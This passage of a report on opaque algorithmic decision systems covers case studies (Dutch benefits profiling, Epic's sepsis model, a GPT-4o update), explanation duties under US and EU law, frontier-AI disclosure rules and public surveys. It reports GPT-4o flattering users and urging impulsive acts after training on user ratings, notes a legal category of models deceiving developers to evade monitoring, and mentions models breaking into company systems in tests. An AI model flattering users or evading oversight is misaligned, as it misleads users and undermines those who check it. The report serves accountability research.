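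Journalists brought the matter to public attention. Computable, a Dutch technology publication, reported on a joint investigation by the broadcaster RTL and the newspaper *Trouw* into the treatment of parents with a second nationality. The regulator was also investigating this treatment. The tax authority stopped using the model in November 2019 only because it needed the staff to handle a backlog of objections and complaints. It shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. Managers adopted the formal assessment of the model's privacy risks in March 2021, eight months after the shutdown.

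Anyone who read the model's list of inputs would have seen that it included nationality. The tax authority's analysts and developers worked with the model's data, but parents didn't have the list. Finding out how heavily the model weighted nationality would be harder, and would require either examining its calculation or testing it with pairs of applications that differed only in nationality. The regulator didn't need to know the weight to find a violation.

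Deleting nationality as an input would not necessarily have ended the unequal treatment, since other facts about a family, such as its address, can indicate nationality. Detecting that requires comparing results across groups, as in the pymetrics study. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the regulator was still urging the tax authority to draw up a plan for checking its automated selection tools, almost seven years after nationality was removed from this one.

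### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that kills many hospital patients and is hard to recognise early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical-records software, released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on AUC, a measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, where guessing would score 0.5.

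*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, and it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Doctors had often acted in time anyway. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, the group it could have helped most.

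In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains the gap between the model's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, even if they recognised it late. Antibiotics were also among its inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score, and the model was then credited with predicting what the doctor already suspected. The Michigan team excluded scores from after clinicians had acted.

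Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and the two sides defined sepsis differently. Still, later results mostly support the critics. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and got an AUC of 0.65. Performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

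Inspecting the model would probably have helped more here than in the other cases. The original version was a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum like the scorecard's. Disclosing its inputs would have been enough to let a clinician notice antibiotics among them and spot the circularity before any hospital switched it on. Measuring how badly the model performed still required patient data, and many hospitals install such tools without checking them on their own patients.

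Epic's 2022 revision of its sepsis model complicates the case for readable models. The company replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, which are much harder to follow, and the new version works better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. The improvement can't be credited to the added complexity alone, because Epic also addressed the earlier flaws in method and let hospitals tune the model on their own records. Most of the new version's alarms are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

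By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though some would not have used it during the few days the update was live. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but published no count of people harmed.

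A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), discusses the cause. In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers by several measures, called reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

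OpenAI's tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the tests required before release did not include one for sycophancy, and managers went ahead. They later called this the wrong decision. Two days of monitoring real use after the release made the problem clear. On Sunday evening OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

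Of the five systems, only GPT-4o is clearly too complex for its makers to interpret. OpenAI could explain what it had rewarded, but neither account describes what changed inside the model. Measuring flattery in the model's activations might have revealed the problem before release. But someone would first have had to think of looking for flattery, and a set of test conversations could then have found it with less effort. An internal method would have had a real advantage if it could compare the old and new models and flag what had changed without being told what to look for.

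Everything known about the cause also comes from the company. Outsiders noticed the behaviour themselves but could not check its explanation.

### How the cases compare

| Case | People exposed | Main failure | How the fault came out | Would looking inside have found it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 18,610 scored in one county in two years | Secrecy, plus a dispute about fairness | Journalists compared scores with later arrests | Yes for the disputed inputs, no for the unequal errors |
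| Health-care algorithm | Millions of patients | Target: cost in place of illness | Researchers compared scores with patients' health | No, asking what it predicted was enough |
| Dutch benefits model | Up to about 583,000 households | Secrecy about an unlawful input | Journalists and a regulator | Yes, from the list of inputs |
| Epic sepsis model | Patients at hundreds of hospitals | Target and testing | A hospital's researchers tested it on their own records | Partly, from the list of inputs |
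| GPT-4o update | Up to 500 million weekly users | Testing | OpenAI watched real use after release | Possibly, but a sycophancy test would have been simpler |

Sorting the cases this way takes some judgement. Epic's model could count as a failure of secrecy, for example, since publication would have exposed its use of antibiotics. But the main fault in each of the five cases was something other than internals that nobody could understand. GPT-4o comes closest, because OpenAI did not foresee how its changes would combine. The cases call for publishing the inputs and the target, testing on local data, and checking the results for different groups of people. These remedies are mostly cheaper than interpretability research.

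### Faults that nobody has found

Five cases cannot show how often opaque systems cause harm. Estimating that would require knowing how many such systems are in use and examining a representative sample, including systems that nobody has complained about. These five are well known because the failures were striking and somebody obtained the data. Most of the figures also count people exposed to a system, so they are a poor measure of how many were worse off than they would have been without it.

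The absence of a case that depended on unreadable internals is weaker evidence against such faults than it seems, because people found the documented faults mainly by checking inputs, outputs and results. Suppose deployed systems have 100 serious faults. Outside checks can reveal 50 of them, and investigators find 25 of those. The other 50 lie deep in the internals, and investigators find only one. If someone picks five of the 26 known faults at random, there is about a four in five chance that none of them is a deep fault. The numbers are invented, but with these numbers a record like this one would be likely even though half of all serious faults were deep.

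The set also leaves out AI systems that act on their own, like the models that broke into real companies' computers during security tests in 2026.

Undetected faults are probably most common where nobody can observe the right answer. ProPublica could look up who was arrested again, and the Michigan researchers could see which patients developed sepsis. But a bank that wrongly refuses a loan never finds out that the applicant would have repaid it, so nobody can find the mistake in the bank's records.

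## What laws and courts require to be explained

When a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, the applicant may be the only person who can spot the mistake, but only if the bank explains why it refused. US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and European law gives people a broader right to learn how an automated decision about them was made. Newer rules for frontier models mostly require developers to describe how they look for dangers and guard against them.

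| Rule | Who must explain to whom | What they must explain | Can an opaque model comply? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender to refused applicant | The main reasons, specifically and accurately | Only if the lender can identify them | In force |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Organisation behind an automated decision to the person affected | How her data led to the result | Probably | In force |
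| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Maker of a high-risk system to the organisation using it | Enough to interpret and use the output | Probably | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using a high-risk system to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably | Start date passed, effect unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer to the public and the state | Safety practices and risk assessments | Yes | In force |
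| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developer to the public and the state | Safety practices and incidents | Yes | Due to start January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers who sign it to the EU's AI Office | Risk assessments and safeguards | Yes | Voluntary |

### A refusal notice under US law

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit, closes an account or turns down a request for a higher limit must give the customer specific reasons or tell her how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, sets out the details in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the notice must give the principal reasons, and these must be factors the lender actually considered or scored.

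If a US lender refused everyone who scored 10 points or more on the five-line card, it would refuse the applicant from the first section, who scored 15.

| Reason in the notice | Does it comply? |
|---|---|
| "You did not reach our qualifying score." | No. Regulation B names this answer as insufficient. |
| "Your credit history is too short." | No. The card doesn't score length of history, even if this is the closest reason on the lender's standard form. |
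| "You have made a payment 30 or more days late, and you are using 60% of your revolving credit limit." | Yes. The card scored both facts, and they were the main reasons. |

The lender can find the main reasons by subtraction. Without the late payment, her total would have been 6, and without the card balances, it would have been 9, so either change would have got her the loan. With fewer than eight credit lines, her total would have been 14, and the lender would still have refused her.

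None of this arithmetic has to appear in the notice. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. She therefore learns which facts to check for errors, but not that paying off her cards would have been enough. (A real lender would also need legal advice on the card's age item, because the Act restricts discrimination by age.)

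The lender might instead use a network like Nubank's, with 291 items and a long record of transactions. The CFPB circular bars lenders from using a complex algorithm that leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand their own model is no defence. Many lenders would turn to an after-the-fact explanation, but the circular notes that these methods only approximate the model. The lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

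An obvious way to check an explanation is to change the fact it names and run the model again. This can fail when reasons overlap. For example, a second applicant who is 40 and has nine credit lines, no mortgage, a late payment and credit cards at their limit scores 20 points. Removing the late payment leaves 11 and clearing the cards leaves 10, so she is refused either way, and a lender that looked only at the decision might conclude that neither fact mattered. Looking at the score would solve the problem here because the scorecard just adds up points. In a network, the effect of one fact can depend on many others. A lender could try all 32 combinations of five facts, but 291 facts have about 4 × 10⁸⁷ combinations even if each can take only two values. In practice it can test only a tiny fraction of them, which may not be enough.

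In a second circular, from September 2023, the CFPB warned that a reason such as "purchasing history" would generally be too vague and that lenders should name the specific behaviour. A lender may be unable to identify that behaviour if it uses a network that condenses hundreds of coded purchases into a list of numbers.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, in a batch of 67 guidance documents that appears to have included the 2023 one. The duty to give accurate reasons still applies, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not repeal. But a refused applicant can no longer cite a current CFPB statement that a lender must not use a model it can't explain.

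### A €10 phone contract and the European standard

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles people subject to any of these automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

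In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for lenders to avoid these duties by buying scores from an agency. Before then, the agency could say that the lender made the decision, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the score worked. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter or end a contract. The agency therefore owes the explanation too, though the ruling did not settle how much it has to explain.

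*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU, concerned an Austrian woman, identified only as CK, whom a mobile operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and it supplied a score that showed very good credit. It then claimed that trade secrecy protected any further information.

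An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law. The agency gave CK no further information, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it considered the agency's existing answer good enough. CK sued again, and the second court appointed an expert, who said she should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave to each of her details, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

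In February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling, the Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and in terms that are easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The court also held that complexity doesn't excuse a company from giving an explanation.

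Under the judgment, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed her result. This kind of explanation is often possible even for an opaque model. The applicant with the scorecard might be told, "With no late payment, we would have approved you." A bank with a neural network can produce a similar sentence by changing one input and running the model again. The sentence is true of the model even if nobody understands its calculation, though the bank still has to choose which of many possible changes to mention. The US notice has to name the main factors but can leave out what would have changed the outcome. A European explanation of this kind could include that change without naming the main factors.

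The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible explanation is not enough, but the judgment gives CK no way to test the explanation herself and leaves more of that work to authorities and courts. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The judgment ruled out an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Eric Loomis's judges let the weights in COMPAS stay secret and required only a written warning.

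Disclosing a model's secret details to a judge works well when the model is a short sum like COMPAS, but a judge who received the weights of a neural network like Nubank's would still have to rely mostly on outside testing.

The GDPR may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, one of which would have weakened Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital-rights group EDRi. EDRi found that the member states' first compromise draft had dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament. For now, the existing articles and the 2025 judgment apply.

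### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) and those in products such as medical devices (Annex I). Article 13 requires the maker to supply instructions and to design the system so that the deployer, the organisation using it, can interpret the output and use it properly. The article doesn't require an interpretable model, so a maker could probably comply with a neural network by documenting how accurate it is, where it fails and what a given score means. Such documentation is closer to Broniatowski's "interpretation" than to an account of the mechanism.

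*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives the person affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of a system's output, which Article 22 of the GDPR often does not. A bank might comply by saying that a loan officer weighed the applicant's risk score and income, and that the score was the deciding factor. The applicant would still not know why her score was so bad, although a court could read "main elements" more broadly.

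EU legislators postponed many of the high-risk rules in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended *Article 113* implies that it kept its original date of 2 August 2026.

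It is unclear whether Article 86 has any effect before December 2027. The article applies to high-risk systems, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III and don't apply until then. A refused applicant could argue that Article 86 already covers her bank's model because the model is listed in Annex III. The bank could answer that no system on that list is legally high-risk yet.

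The bank can also argue that, under the amended Act, a high-risk system already in use when Chapter III starts to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. This rule favours the later start. It also creates a loophole, because a bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could avoid Article 86 indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

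### Who holds the evidence

CK's phone company refused her, but the credit agency knew how the score worked. Jankov and Piernot (2026) say in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't have the evidence to do so. One decision can involve a software supplier, a cloud service, the developer of an underlying model and the deployer's own rules. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings, cut-off or later processing that shaped the result.

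Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan in March, its supplier updates the model in June, and she asks for an explanation in September. The lender runs her March data through the current model, which approves her. The lender can explain what would change the current model's answer, but not why the old model refused her. If nobody kept the old version, no interpretability method can recover the reason for the refusal. Keeping old versions and their settings is ordinary record-keeping, and contracts with suppliers could require it now.

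### Human review

A company has a legal reason to put a person in charge of the final decision, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. But a reviewer who can't follow the model has little basis for overruling it, and may simply approve whatever it recommends.

Some financial supervisors seem to share this doubt. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. The volume of decisions helps to explain why. Nubank scores more than 100 million customers a day. If a person spent one minute on each score, the bank would need over 200,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

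Article 22 offers review only of the decisions that customers contest, which is far more practical. The reviewer can correct a late payment recorded by mistake, or consider a payslip the model never saw, without understanding the model's weights. This can fix errors in one person's file, but it is a poor way to find errors in the model. To find those, a supervisor would do better to hold a named executive responsible for testing the model.

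### What frontier developers must disclose

People affected by a frontier model's behaviour often have not applied for anything, so there is no rejection to explain. The rules for these models instead require developers to show that they are managing serious risks.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The law doesn't require developers to examine a model's internal workings, although a developer that judges its model only by its outputs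 might never notice such deception.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar publication duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) offers developers a way to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, those obligations have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter report their risk assessments and safeguards to the EU's AI Office. The code's examples of safeguards include new methods for making a model's written reasoning transparent. This comes closer to interpretability than anything in the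 two state laws, but signatories can choose other safeguards, and written reasoning may not match the calculation behind it.

The July 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act let the AI Office order companies to provide access to their AI systems and "explanations relating to" them. This power covers many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT. The Office can fine companies that don't comply. The amended Act doesn't define an explanation, so a developer might answer with training records and test results.

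The United States has no equivalent federal law. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. By late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a revised version and two other proposals. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026. Evaluators inside a company could in principle examine a model's activations, but the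 proposals mainly concern evaluating models and blocking dangerous ones, rather than explaining how they work.

### Should the law require interpretability?

US credit law bars lenders from using a model to refuse people if they can't give accurate reasons, but it doesn't specify how to produce those reasons. Lenders that want to use an opaque model therefore have to pay for a way to explain it, which creates an incentive to develop better methods. A voluntary standard would give firms much less incentive, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted even a binding one for years.

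The main objection is that nobody yet knows what to require for frontier models. Dario Amodei, who wants interpretability to advance quickly, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the practice was too undeveloped for governments to mandate and that it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. Amodei has a stake in the question because he heads a company that such a mandate would bind, but Sharkey and colleagues also think the field has far to go. The AI Act's delays offer some support too, since its standards ran late even though its duties are much less demanding than explaining a neural network's calculation.

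An immature test could also reassure people too much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden fault, and that a compulsory internal test catches 6 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the sound models. It flags about 56 models, 50 of them wrongly. About 944 pass, including 4 with the fault, so a model that passes has about a 0.4% chance of having the fault, down from 1%. A pass is useful alongside other checks, but it could be dangerous for a regulator to treat it as proof of safety. Nobody can estimate the real numbers with much confidence, because working out how many hidden faults a test misses requires some other way of finding them.

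The objection is much weaker for credit than for chatbots. A lender that can't explain its network can go back to a scorecard, lose some accuracy and stay in business. A chatbot developer has no readable model to fall back on, so the same rule would amount to a ban. Regulators can reasonably require accurate reasons where a readable model would work, and ask frontier developers for evidence that can be compared over time. The AI Office could begin without a new law by asking which internal tests a developer ran before a release, what they found, and which known faults the tests missed.

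## Surveys and citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

Laws that require explanations reflect a judgement that explanations are worth having despite some drawbacks, which may include less accurate decisions. Researchers have asked the public how they weigh accuracy against explanation. The share of people who put accuracy first ranges from 8% in a UK survey to 92% in a vote on matching donated kidneys to patients. Much of that gap comes from differences in the options researchers gave them.

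### A question with an easy way out

For *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), two UK research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, told people in Britain that AI often aims to make decisions faster and more accurately than humans can, but that explaining those decisions may not always be possible. Given four answers to choose from, only 10% of people chose accuracy over explanation, while 26% wanted an explanation in some circumstances and 22% in all circumstances, even if it made the decision less accurate. The largest group, 31%, said that humans should always make the decisions and explain them.

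The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) published a second round of the survey under the same title, with 3,513 people across the UK. This time 8% chose accuracy, and 62% always wanted an explanation, including 37% who wanted humans to decide.

However, the most popular answer, that a human should decide, doesn't show whether people think a machine should give up accuracy to provide an explanation. Without the people who chose it, the 62% falls to 25%. The researchers also didn't specify how much less accurate an explainable system would be, so one person may have imagined a few extra mistakes and another a useless system.

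People's concerns also depended on what the AI was used for. In the second round, 54% ticked unclear decision-making as a concern about AI that assesses loans or welfare claims, compared with 41% for AI that looks for cancer in scans.

### Important until it costs something

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK, asking how much they value explanations of AI decisions and what they would give up for them. The researchers mostly used the word "explainable", and told participants it meant that someone could explain the AI's decision in non-technical terms, so that people could understand how the AI reached it.

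In the first study, 170 people rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 real uses, even if it performed accurately, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The median rating was 5 for parole decisions, 3 for political news and 2 for organising photos. Ratings did not clearly differ between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a human. Two further samples, of 258 Americans and 246 Britons, matched their national populations in age, race and gender. Their average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68 respectively. In both countries, high-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points more than low-stakes ones, and uses that allocated something scarce scored about 0.6 points more than those that did not.

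Most of the uses that involved scarcity also had high stakes, so the researchers varied the two separately. They showed 84 people four versions of each of five cases, including vaccine allocation and hiring. Higher stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49, perhaps because people want to check that scarce resources were shared fairly. In another study, 261 people considered models that were between 60% and 90% accurate, and cared only slightly less about explanations when the models were more accurate.

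In the last two studies, 112 and then 1,344 people moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, both groups favoured accuracy. They favoured it more strongly when stakes were high or resources were scarce, even though these were also the conditions in which people valued explanations most.

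Respondents leaned only modestly towards accuracy, with the average answer about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. If the answers followed a bell curve, roughly 60% of them would be on the accuracy side. In the larger study, the effects of stakes and scarcity were extremely small. The slider was also biased towards accuracy, because an AI that is not at all accurate is useless however well someone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of accuracy, which mentioned mistakes, may have pushed people the same way. A person willing to lose two percentage points of accuracy to get an explanation had no clear way to say so.

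### Two juries, four decisions

Unlike a survey, a citizens' jury gives people days to hear evidence and debate it. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two five-day juries held in Coventry and Manchester in February and March 2019. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, commissioned them with a patient-safety research centre.

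The organisers advertised mainly on a job website and received 451 applications. They chose 18 people for each jury, aiming to match England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also aimed to match the range of views on automated decisions in an earlier national survey. Telephone interviews ruled out people with expertise or a conflict of interest. Each juror received £500 plus expenses.

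*Project explAIn* (2019), by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, describes how 36 jurors weighed accuracy against explanations in AI systems. One expert explained this trade-off to them and another explained the law. A third then argued for accuracy and a fourth for explanations. In every scenario, the jurors chose between the same three invented systems. A full explanation meant that a person could trace the system's reasoning from start to end, and a partial one meant knowing which facts mattered but not how they mattered. The jurors discussed each scenario and then voted anonymously.

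| Decision | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the health scenarios, most jurors cared most about survival. Of every 1,000 stroke decisions, the most accurate system would get 50 wrong, and the fully explained one would get 250 wrong. One juror compared getting a kidney match to winning the lottery, since the winner doesn't need to know the order of the balls. Jurors who wanted some explanation thought it could help patients avoid another stroke or improve their chances of getting a kidney.

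Jurors saw less need for accuracy in recruitment because they doubted that there was always one best person for a job. But a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time.

Stakes were high in the criminal justice scenario too, yet most jurors gave up some accuracy for an explanation. Some hoped an explanation would expose bias or help police and offenders discuss the decision. Others didn't believe that AI could judge whether someone would reoffend, and one thought accuracy mattered less because the data were subjective. These sceptics were doubting the 95% accuracy figure more than agreeing to give up accuracy. The health-care algorithm that wrongly used cost as a measure of illness shows why such doubts are reasonable.

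According to HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester, most jurors felt that automated decisions generally need no explanation in situations where people wouldn't usually explain their own.

The health votes were so one-sided that the small number of jurors matters little, but the other results are less certain. On recruitment, Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. The witnesses for the health scenarios also included a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke support worker. In the other scenarios, jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender.

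### Who is responsible for the diagnosis

A Danish survey found a much stronger preference for explanations in health care. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, used a method called choice-based conjoint analysis, which infers what matters to people from what they choose. Each of 1,027 adults answered 12 questions, and each time picked one of three imaginary AI systems or none of them. The systems varied in six features. If people keep picking systems with a certain feature even when the rest of the description is worse, a statistical model gives that feature a high score. The four features that mattered most were:

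| Feature | Best option (score) | Worst option (score) | Gap | Published weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Doctor (1.900) | AI system (−1.900) | 3.800 | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As good as for a doctor's decision (1.106) | None (−0.836) | 1.942 | 27.3% |
| Check for discrimination | Tested (0.602) | Not tested (−0.602) | 1.204 | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a doctor (0.267) | As good as a doctor (−0.319) | 0.586 | 6.6% |

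A feature's weight is roughly its gap divided by 7.9, the total of all six gaps. This gives about 25% for explanation and 7% for performance, close to the published figures.

The worst AI that respondents could choose was still as good as a doctor, so the low weight they gave to performance doesn't mean that Danes are indifferent to wrong diagnoses. Ploug and colleagues accept that including worse AIs would probably have changed the result.

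Adding up the scores gives a rough comparison of whole systems. An unexplained decision for which a doctor is responsible scores 1.06, while a fully explained decision for which the AI is responsible scores −0.79. The average respondent would therefore give up the explanation before the doctor's responsibility. But the respondents didn't have to consider whether a doctor could sensibly overrule an AI that gave no explanation.

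The same calculations suggest that the choice of performance levels doesn't fully explain why the Danes and the jurors disagreed. The juries' middle system matched a human expert and gave a partial explanation, while their most accurate system beat the expert but gave none. The nearest Danish equivalents score −0.59 and −0.57, which are nearly equal, yet the jurors preferred the more accurate system by 31 votes to 5 for strokes and 33 to 2 for kidneys. The jurors had considered particular patients and knew that this system would get ten more decisions right in every hundred, whereas the Danes read only that a system was "significantly better".

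Conjoint results also depend on which features the researchers include. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) ran a conjoint survey in which about 9,000 Americans chose between decision-makers for bail and bank loans. Respondents wanted much the same performance from algorithms as from humans. But the descriptions of the decision-makers didn't mention explanations, so the results can't show how much performance people would give up for an explanation.

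### Health polling in 2025 and 2026

In the most recent large survey, the Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), 8,000 people in the UK chose which of two aims was more important when using AI in health care. Half chose making the tools as accurate as possible, and half chose being able to explain their results. The same people preferred human checks to the fastest possible test results by 70% to 30%, and plenty of evidence that tools work to having them quickly by 72% to 28%. Those who chose explanation didn't have to accept any particular number of extra mistakes, so the survey didn't measure how much accuracy they would give up.

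People who discussed the subject at length again favoured accuracy. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for AI* (2026) describes workshops with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Participants made accuracy their highest priority for regulation and generally expected AI to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They also wanted human oversight, monitoring after release and clear accountability. Ipsos doesn't list explanation among its main findings.

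Ipsos did this work for the Health Foundation, which was advising a national commission on regulating AI in health care. Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) conclude in their report for the commission, *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*, that people largely support AI in health care as long as there are strong safeguards, with accuracy and human oversight essential.

### How far to trust the answers

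Quick surveys can reach thousands of people, but many respondents are considering the subject for the first time. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's second round, only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether people will repay loans, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses welfare claims. Juries and workshops give people time to learn, but they involve few people and rely on the organisers to choose fair witnesses. Forced-choice questions show what people would give up, but only within the range of options offered. For health care, the juries are probably the best guide to what people would choose if they faced a large loss of accuracy, while the Danish survey is more useful when every available system is already as good as a doctor.

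Nearly everyone in these studies judged an imaginary system without knowing what it would decide about them. Someone who expects a bank to approve her loan may see little point in an explanation until it refuses her. CK, the Austrian woman a phone company turned down, cared enough to go to court twice. Ploug and colleagues found no significant link between people's recent contact with the health service and their preferences, but Danish hospitals weren't yet using AI as advanced as the systems in the survey. A survey of people whom a real model had refused would test this better.

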